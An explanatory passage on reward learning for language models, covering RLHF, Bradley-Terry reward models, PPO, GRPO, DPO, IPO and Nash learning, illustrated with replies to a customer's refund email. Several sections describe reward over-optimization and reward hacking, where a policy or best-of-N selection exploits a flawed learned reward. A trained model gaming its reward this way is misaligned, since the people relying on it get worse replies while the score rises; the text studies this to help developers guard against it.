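# Learning rewards from human preferences or from demonstrations, and what can be done through an API alone

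## What are the two ways of learning a reward for a language model?

Reward learning is a family of methods for steering a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, towards responses that people want. The reward is a number that rates a response to a given prompt, with higher numbers for better responses. For most requests, nobody can write down a rule for computing this number, so developers fit one to either of two main kinds of human data, preferences or demonstrations.

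Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring function to these choices, then train the model to produce responses that score well. Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) extended it to many kinds of ordinary requests and called the result InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

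A demonstration is a prompt with a response that someone wrote or chose as an example to follow. Developers can look for a score under which the demonstrated responses count as good behaviour. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), has a longer history in robotics than in language models, where it is the less common way to learn a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) observe in *InverseRLignment* that developers had mostly used demonstrations for direct imitation, without learning a reward first.

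### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models, Lambert describes how they generate a response. Software cuts the text into tokens (chunks of words), the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the response is complete. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation is called a policy. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one can also think of the policy as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

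The parameters are the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. Modern models have billions to trillions of them. To update the model, a training program takes a piece of text that should become more likely, computes the direction in which changing each parameter would raise that text's probability (the gradient), and moves all the parameters a tiny step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times with other pieces of text. A step that makes one polite reply more likely also shifts the probabilities of many other replies, so training on a few thousand examples can change behaviour on prompts that no example covered.

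### Why the reward has no formula

A customer writes to an online kitchen equipment shop that her blender arrived with a cracked jug, that this is her third email, and that she wants her money back. A good reply apologises without grovelling, settles the refund, promises nothing the shop won't do and stops after a few sentences. These qualities are hard to turn into a formula for scoring replies. Giving points for apologies leads to replies with too many of them, while giving points for brevity leads to replies that are too short, such as "Refunded."

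Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process, the standard mathematical frame of reinforcement learning. The prompts supply the starting situations, the tokens are the actions, and each action leads to the next situation by adding its token to the text. Only the reward is missing. Even when a reward is available, it is usually a single number for the finished reply, with no indication of which tokens contributed to it.

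Some tasks don't have this problem. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics exercise against a key, and developers now train heavily on such verifiable rewards. But a reply to the angry customer can't be checked this way, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in their review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that only a limited subset of tasks can.

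People also don't share a single standard that a better formula could capture. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, but the contractors still agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, which the team considered high for such a hard task. Any learned reward therefore reflects the preferences of particular people. For InstructGPT, the team said these were mostly its labelers and researchers.

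### One request, two records

What people can do is judge a reply, or show one.

Suppose the model drafts two replies to the blender email. Reply A apologises for the jug and for the two unanswered emails, confirms a full refund and says when the money will arrive. Reply B cites the returns policy and links to a form. An annotator picks A. The preference record is then a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) containing the customer's email, reply A marked "preferred" and reply B marked "rejected". It doesn't show why the annotator picked A, how much better A was, or whether A was any good, since the annotator might have disliked both.

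A demonstration of the same case is a pair (x, y*), where x is the customer's email and y* is the reply that the shop's best support agent sent. The pair includes no bad reply for contrast. It also doesn't show which features made the reply good, and this matters a great deal when learning a reward from such pairs. For example, nothing in the data marks the refund date as more important than the agent's habit of signing off "Warmest wishes, Dana".

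Whether preferences or demonstrations are easier to get depends on who is collecting them. In their 2025 review, Sun and van der Schaar argue that people are usually better at picking the better of two responses than at writing a full one, and that asking users for ideal responses at scale costs too much. But some demonstrations already exist. Their 2024 paper gives the example of conversations between expert support agents and customers, so a shop with five years of these transcripts doesn't need to ask anyone to write new responses.

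### The usual pipeline

InstructGPT's three-stage recipe is still the standard way to explain how the pieces fit together, and it uses both kinds of record.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations. The team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to reproduce them token by token. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** For some 33,000 prompts, models generated several responses each, and labelers ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one sitting produced many comparisons. The team then took a language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred response of each pair the higher number. (The Bradley-Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of preference, supplies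 the exact rule.)
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses likelier.

The team could then collect comparisons on the improved policy's responses and run the second and third stages again.

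In a cross-validation test, the reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The learned score matched a given person's choice about as often as another person would have, but it was still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. The last stage searches for responses that maximise this score.

Hence the penalty in the objective that the last stage maximises:

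$$
\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]
$$

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π generates, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the SFT stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is computed by dividing each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference policy, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the current policy's responses. If the two policies are identical, the result is zero. A response that is eight times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy contributes log 8, about 2.1, so with β set to 0.1 it needs about 0.2 more reward to offset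 the penalty. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook usually called the RLHF Book, describes β as the setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point during training.

Without the penalty, training can raise the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls, which is called reward over-optimization. If the shop's annotators tended to prefer apologetic replies, the top score might go to a four-paragraph apology that never mentions the refund. The RLHF Book lists more obvious symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and many special characters, and reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty against a reference policy. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model had some training on, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

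The recipe worked well in 2022. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. From worst to best, the overall ranking was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the good prompt, the model after SFT alone, and the models after reinforcement learning. This ranking doesn't show that preferences are better than demonstrations, because the top models were trained on both and with a different training method. Nobody in that experiment learned a reward from the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how well that would have worked.

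Training recipes have since grown, and a reward learned from people is now one component among several. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, uses about a million examples in the SFT stage and about a million preference pairs, followed by training on verifiable rewards. In 2026, several laboratories train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 uses nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 uses more than ten.

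### Using a reward without training the policy

A reward model is useful even if the policy's parameters never change. Best-of-N means drawing N responses to a prompt, scoring each with the reward model and keeping the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the shop would generate sixteen replies to the blender email and send the highest-scoring one.

According to Sun and van der Schaar's 2025 review, best-of-N can compete with reinforcement learning in quality, and researchers often use it to test reward models because the results don't depend on the quirks of a training algorithm. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation once, during training, whereas best-of-N multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

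Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that drawing more samples can make results worse through reward hacking, a form of over-optimization. The top scorer among four ordinary replies is probably decent, but ten thousand replies may include an unusual one that the reward model badly overrates, and best-of-N will pick it.

### What "offline" rules out

"Offline" means learning from a fixed record, and writers on this subject use it for at least two restrictions. It can mean a ban on new human labels or a ban on new responses from the model, and either restriction can apply without the other.

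| Procedure | New human labels? | New responses from the model? |
|---|---|---|
| People rate each response as the policy produces it | yes | yes |
| Fixed preference data, then a reward model and reinforcement learning | no | yes |
| Annotators compare replies from an old archive | yes | no |
| SFT on a fixed set of demonstrations | no | no |

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) calls RLHF online and direct preference optimization (DPO) offline. DPO fits the policy to preference data without a separate reward model, and in its basic form it belongs beside SFT in the last row of the table. But InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used no new labels, so one could fairly call that stage offline too, if "offline" means that annotators provide no new labels during training.

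*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) traces the confusion to the two things a learner normally gets from its environment, which are feedback and the dynamics (what happens after each action). In classical offline reinforcement learning, the learner can get neither. A program that learns to drive from recorded journeys cannot find out what would have happened if the driver had steered differently, unless it tries this in a real car. Most developers of language models cannot afford live human feedback on every response, so they also work from a fixed record, and at first sight they seem to have the same problem.

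The dynamics of text are trivial, because appending a token to the current text gives the next state. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) apply this to demonstrations and argue that access to the dynamics, rather than access to annotators, determines whether a problem is online or offline. For example, a shop with ten thousand old email transcripts and no budget for annotation can still have the model write new replies to all the emails and compare them with what the agents wrote.

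The difference matters because SFT trains the model only on text that the agents wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. One odd phrase puts it in a situation that the transcripts never contained, where it is more likely to produce another. Sun cites a theoretical result that the bound on expected mistakes grows with the square of the sequence length for a learner that trains only on the expert's situations, but in proportion to the length for one that trains on its own. Doubling the length of a reply therefore roughly quadruples the first bound and roughly doubles the second.

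However, as Sun also notes, the better bound assumes that the expert is available to say what the right move would have been in each situation the learner reaches, and a file of old transcripts can't do that. Sampling gives the shop new replies but no verdict on them. The learned reward has to supply the verdict, so the benefit of sampling depends on how good the reward is. The argument also covers only a single reply. In a longer conversation, the dynamics include what the customer writes back, which no rule about appending tokens can predict.

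The shop's choice between the two kinds of reward depends on data, training and access. It has to weigh the price of paid comparisons against that of transcripts it may already own, and consider how much each contributes to a good reply. It also needs to know whether a reward learned from demonstrations improves on plain imitation, and whether it can match one learned from preferences. Access may decide the choice before data or training does. Most shops rent their model through an API, an interface that takes text in and sends text back, and they can't run SFT or PPO themselves without the model's parameters.

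## How is a reward learned from human preferences, and what does DPO remove?

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every reply, but an annotator only chooses which of two replies is better. Developers usually convert these choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for ranking things from paired comparisons, such as sports teams from match results.

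### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has a hidden strength, a positive number. As Lambert presents it, the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's share of their combined strength. Neural networks output numbers of either sign, so developers write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be anything. Dividing top and bottom by the preferred item's strength then gives

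$$
P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^{+})}}{e^{r(x,y^{+})}+e^{r(x,y^{-})}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the kitchen shop's reward model scores reply A (the apology and refund) at 2.0 and reply B (the link to a form) at 1.0. Their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so A's share of the total is 0.731. Equal scores would give A a share of 0.5, and a three-point lead would give it 0.953.

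To fit the scores, developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A product of thousands of probabilities is hard to work with, so they take logarithms, average them and reverse the sign. The result is a loss to minimise:

$$
\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{+},y^{-})}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]
$$

The annotator picked A, so this pair adds −log 0.731, or 0.313, to the loss. If she had picked B, it would have added −log 0.269, or 1.313. A surprising choice also moves the scores further, because the push on the gap between them is proportional to the probability the model gave to the option she rejected, which is 0.269 if she picked A and 0.731 if she picked B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

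When many people judge the same pair of responses, A and B, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by the logarithm of the odds of picking A. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, that gap is log(73/27), or about 1.0. If all 100 pick A, no gap minimizes the loss, because a larger one always lowers it a little more.

### Why the scores have no zero

Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the gap between them nor the loss. The same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ by such an amount also have the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. This is because a policy only chooses among responses to a given prompt.

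But it means that scores for different prompts aren't comparable. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon ran one public reward model over several public preference datasets while turning a public base model into an assistant. The average rejected response in Arena Human Preference scored 12.08, while the average preferred response in HH-RLHF, a collection of short dialogues, scored −4.23. This doesn't show that Arena's rejected responses are better than HH-RLHF's preferred ones, because the training loss doesn't set a common zero point for different prompts.

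Developers could make rewards comparable across prompts by having annotators compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within one prompt. In their simulations, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models, especially where a model's answers to the same prompt were too similar to tell apart. However, the simulated annotator was a reward model, which can score any answer, whereas a person may have no opinion on whether a refund email is better than a proof about triangles.

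### Building the reward model

In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. Its 130 models went through more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating each model's score separately. A single comparison is far too little data to do the same for a response. Separate estimates would also be useless for a response that no annotator has seen.

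The reward model therefore has to predict the score from the text. Developers often build it from a copy of the SFT model, with an output layer that produces a single number, as in InstructGPT. The network scores the preferred response and then the rejected one, each together with the prompt, using the same parameters both times. The loss compares the two scores, and its gradient updates the network.

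Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough, a neural network's estimates approach it as comparisons accumulate, up to an additive constant. Their proof covers a simpler design, in which a small network scores fixed numerical summaries of the text. Their theory also supports comparing responses of fairly similar quality, because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends, so a reward gap of eight points gives almost the same probability of preference as a gap of ten.

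The rejected responses matter as much as the preferred ones. They can come from the current policy, an earlier version of it, an adversarial generator or human writers, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that their source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. If every rejected reply in the shop's data links to a form, the reward model may learn little more than to give lower scores to replies with links.

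### How PPO and GRPO use the score

Reinforcement learning changes a response's probability by an amount that depends on the response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. PPO and its newer variant GRPO (group relative policy optimization) differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict from an unfinished response what reward the finished one will earn. GRPO has no value model. It draws several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each response's score to get its advantage. If four replies to the blender email score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0 and the advantages are +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The standard version then divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the advantages. Larger groups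 give a less noisy average, and in some stages Chang and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 256 prompts at every step.

Counting the networks in each procedure gives the following memory bill. DPO is in the table for comparison.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | New responses during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a KL penalty | policy, value model | reference policy, reward model | yes |
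| GRPO with a KL penalty | policy | reference policy, reward model | yes |
| DPO | policy | reference policy | no |

A network in training can take several times the memory of a frozen one of the same size, because the software also stores a gradient and running averages for each parameter. Reward models can also be smaller than the policy. Rufus-Air's has 8 billion parameters, against 106 billion for the policy, so removing it would have saved the team little memory. Switching to DPO from PPO with a full-sized value model saves much more.

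### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and that one can run this solution backwards. For a single prompt x, the objective is

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

Since r equals β log e^{r/β}, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$
J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}
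$$

This resembles a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator don't add up to 1 and so aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that:

$$
\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}
$$

$$
J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)
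$$

The last term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is π*. Each response's probability under π* is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

The smaller the penalty strength β, the more strongly the best policy favours the reply with the higher reward. Suppose A and B were the only possible replies, their rewards were 2.0 and 1.0, and the reference policy gave each a probability of one half. With β at 1, the best policy gives A a probability of 73.1%. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

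For real text nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. PPO and GRPO get around this by sampling. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)
$$

The unknown Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

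$$
r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}
$$

It is one more amount that depends only on the prompt, and preference data never determine those. What remains is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and insert the difference into the reward model's loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{+},y^{-})}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]
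$$

Each fraction is a response's probability now divided by its probability before training. At the start the two policies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the preferred response's log-ratio to 2, making it 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected response's to −1, making it 37% as likely. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the gap is 0.3. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is now σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss has fallen to 0.554.

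The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight is β times the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order, here 0.1 × 0.426. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

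The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so −1 and −4 give the same loss, 0.554, as +2 and −1. With −1 and −4, the reply that the annotator preferred has become less likely than it was before training. The rejected reply's probability has fallen by a larger factor, and the lost probability has gone to other responses, which no annotator may ever have read.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

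DPO removes the separate reward model, the value model and all sampling during training. It's supervised training on a fixed dataset, much like SFT, except that each example has two responses. Because the dataset doesn't change, a team can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once, store them, and remove the reference policy from memory.

DPO still requires someone to collect preference pairs. Ideally, the reference policy generates the responses in those pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues used public data from an unknown model, they first trained a reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. DPO also needs the log-probability of every response under both the reference policy and the policy being trained, and gradients with respect to the trained policy's parameters. A team that receives only text from an API has neither the log-probabilities nor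 the gradients, so it can use DPO only if the provider runs it.

DPO still learns a reward, as the subtitle of the paper that introduced it suggests ("Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model"). Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio can represent any reward, up to differences that don't change the Bradley-Terry model's predictions, so in theory DPO loses no generality. In practice, a separate reward model is easier to use. The shop could use one to pick the best of sixteen replies, whichever model wrote them. Scoring the same replies with a DPO policy requires computing their probabilities under two full language models, and Sun and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing among responses at answering time as a drawback of methods like DPO.

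### Is the Bradley-Terry assumption sound?

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, distinguishes two approximations in RLHF. The first is that comparisons between responses can be replaced with a score for each response. The second is that a reward model can judge the policy's text even as that text increasingly differs from the reward model's training data. DPO avoids the second approximation, but its derivation still relies on the first.

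According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry formula is correct if each response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with some personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a similar S-shaped curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) represents each response's quality as a distribution and recovers Bradley-Terry as a special case. The exact shape of the curve is probably the least important concern, though.

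**Unanimous choices.** If annotators always prefer A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the reward gap between them is infinite. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever the value of β. With β at 0.1, reducing the loss on one pair to 0.05 requires the log-ratios to differ by almost 30, which makes the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's about eight trillion times its starting value. Most pairs look unanimous in the data because they have only one judgement. A separate reward model also tends towards an infinite gap, but if its training stops at a finite one, β still has some effect in the reinforcement learning stage.

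Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different objective. As *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no ceiling, so going from a 99% win rate to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimization (IPO) maximises the plain probability of winning, which stops at 1. Its loss on a pair is

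$$
\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}
$$

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, the target gap between the log-ratios is 5. The pair worked above has a gap of 3 and a loss of 4, and overshooting to 7 would cost just as much. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a synthetic test with a handful of possible actions showed DPO overfitting where IPO did not.

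*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so each probability can still drift, as in DPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's fixed target can also be too small to overcome the reference policy's preference. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 400 times as likely as the preferred one, a log gap of about 6, then an IPO policy that exactly meets its target of 5 still favours the rejected response by almost 3 to 1.

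**Preferences that go in circles.** Scores force an order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human preferences can form cycles. Nobody has to be irrational for this to happen. Let three annotators rank a warm reply, a fast one and a generous one:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
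|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm | fast | generous |
| 2 | fast | generous | warm |
| 3 | generous | warm | fast |

Two of the three prefer warm to fast, two prefer fast to generous, and two prefer generous to warm. If every pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either reply winning each comparison. If annotators compared warm with fast far more often than the other pairs, warm would get the highest score, only because of which pairs they compared.

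*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together and estimates how likely a judge is to prefer one over the other. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy sends each reply a third of the time. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the starting policy, and the experiments applied this approach to summarising text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in a simpler form of self-play, added a stabilising step and tested the result on large language models. The two repairs are closely related, because a version of IPO that draws fresh responses during training is equivalent to Nash-MD.

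Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how often cycles occur and how badly they distort the scores. The shop also may not want the equilibrium, since whichever reply it sends, two in three customers would have preferred another.

**Disagreement between people.** Even without cycles, a single score has to merge the tastes of different annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward learning as a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule for combining people's preferences that nobody has openly chosen. The rule can violate natural requirements for combining preferences, and annotators can gain by misreporting theirs. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a brisk reply and 40% a warm one. The best-fitting reward gap between them is log 1.5, about 0.4. If these are the only two replies and the reference policy gives each an even chance,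 the optimal policy at β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. At β = 0.1 it sends the brisk reply 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum, so dropping the explicit reward model doesn't settle whose preferences count, as the survey also points out.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, even if its Bradley-Terry probabilities are wrong. They show that an ordinary classifier can do this if it is trained on individual responses, with preferred ones labelled "win" and rejected ones "loss", and its raw output is used as the reward. They compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, choosing the best of 500 responses each time. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were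 wrong, but most human data has more errors than that.

The argument works for best-of-N, where only the order of the scores decides which response wins. It doesn't carry over to PPO or GRPO with a KL penalty, because they trade reward against distance from the reference policy. Raising the top score from 3 to 30 leaves the ranking the same but justifies moving the policy much further from the reference. The argument also doesn't answer the objection about cycles, because cyclic preferences have no correct order to preserve.

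### When the learned reward rises and quality doesn't

The standard experiment on reward over-optimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for the human annotators, and a second reward model learned from its labels. As the team optimized against the learned reward, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Sun and colleagues adopted the gold annotator for their own experiments. A gold model makes true quality easy to measure, but only if we treat its scores as the truth.

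DPO can still over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Training can keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs while the responses the model generates get no better, or get worse. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in performance late in one of their training runs and asked whether over-optimization was the cause, but didn't settle the question.

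Chang and colleagues designed their whole training recipe around this risk. They used rewards that are hard to game, such as checks on mathematics answers, early in training and the learned reward last, so that the policy spent less time optimising it. They also subtracted points from over-long responses, but only when the raw score was positive. That rule is odd because, as shown above, Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine where zero lies, so two reward models that fit the preferences equally well could penalise different responses.

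The team also tracked the reward on prompts from outside the training set, which can reveal a policy that has improved only on its training prompts. Because the same reward model does the scoring, this check can't reveal mistakes in the reward model itself. Finding those requires a different judge, which the team used for the final evaluation.

### DPO against on-policy reinforcement learning

In on-policy training, the policy learns from responses it has just generated. DPO learns from a fixed dataset, which resembles the policy's output less and less as the policy changes. Fresh responses solve that problem only if the reward model scores them accurately, so much of the dispute is about how far to trust a reward model on text unlike its training data.

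The early results favoured DPO. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't get the public PPO model they tested to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO version. They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. These models were small by today's standards, and a PPO model that does no better than a base model is weak evidence of how well PPO can work.

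By 2024 opinion had started to shift towards training a reward model first and then optimising against it. Sun and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues as evidence that this works better than direct methods.

Rufus-Air is a recent large-scale example of on-policy training. Chang and colleagues chose GRPO over DPO for the last training stage so that the reward, from the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, would act on the policy's own responses. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to difficult open-ended prompts with those of an older GPT-4, this stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks that the team monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. The team reports no DPO run from the same starting point, so DPO might have done as well. On creative writing,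 the finished model still trails the official release built on the same base, which scores 60.3%.

Chang and colleagues tried using only the prompts from public preference datasets. They ignored the recorded choices during training because the reward model would score the policy's new responses. When they used the full HH-RLHF set, the model got noticeably worse at coding and instruction following. They then removed pairs with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, and used the prompts from the remaining 75,815 of 112,052 pairs for the final run.

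When the policy was trained on HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. This happened even though HelpSteer3's tasks are more varied than HH-RLHF's and the reward model separated its preferred and rejected responses by more, 6.65 points on average against 4.18. The team thinks the reward model couldn't consistently score the policy's responses to these more complex prompts. A wide gap on a dataset's own responses evidently doesn't guarantee that the reward model will judge new responses well.

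Prompts with detailed instructions or tool use also failed, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met all the constraints. A team planning on-policy training therefore has to test its reward model on the policy's own answers to the training prompts. These failures are not evidence against the preference labels in these datasets, which DPO would have used but this training did not.

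## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

Most developers who have demonstrations copy them directly with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which robotics researchers call behaviour cloning. A learned reward is worth the extra work only if it does better than SFT.

### What SFT copies

Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy, which here means the probability that the kitchen shop's agents would send each possible reply to a given email. The KL divergence between it and the model's policy π splits into two sums:

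$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_E(y\mid x)\log\pi_E(y\mid x)\;-\;\sum_y \pi_E(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)
$$

Training can't change the first sum, which depends only on the agents. The second is the average log-probability that the model gives to the agents' replies. SFT maximises that average, so it minimises the divergence. Sun and van der Schaar show that comparing whole replies leads to the same objective as comparing one token at a time, because a reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

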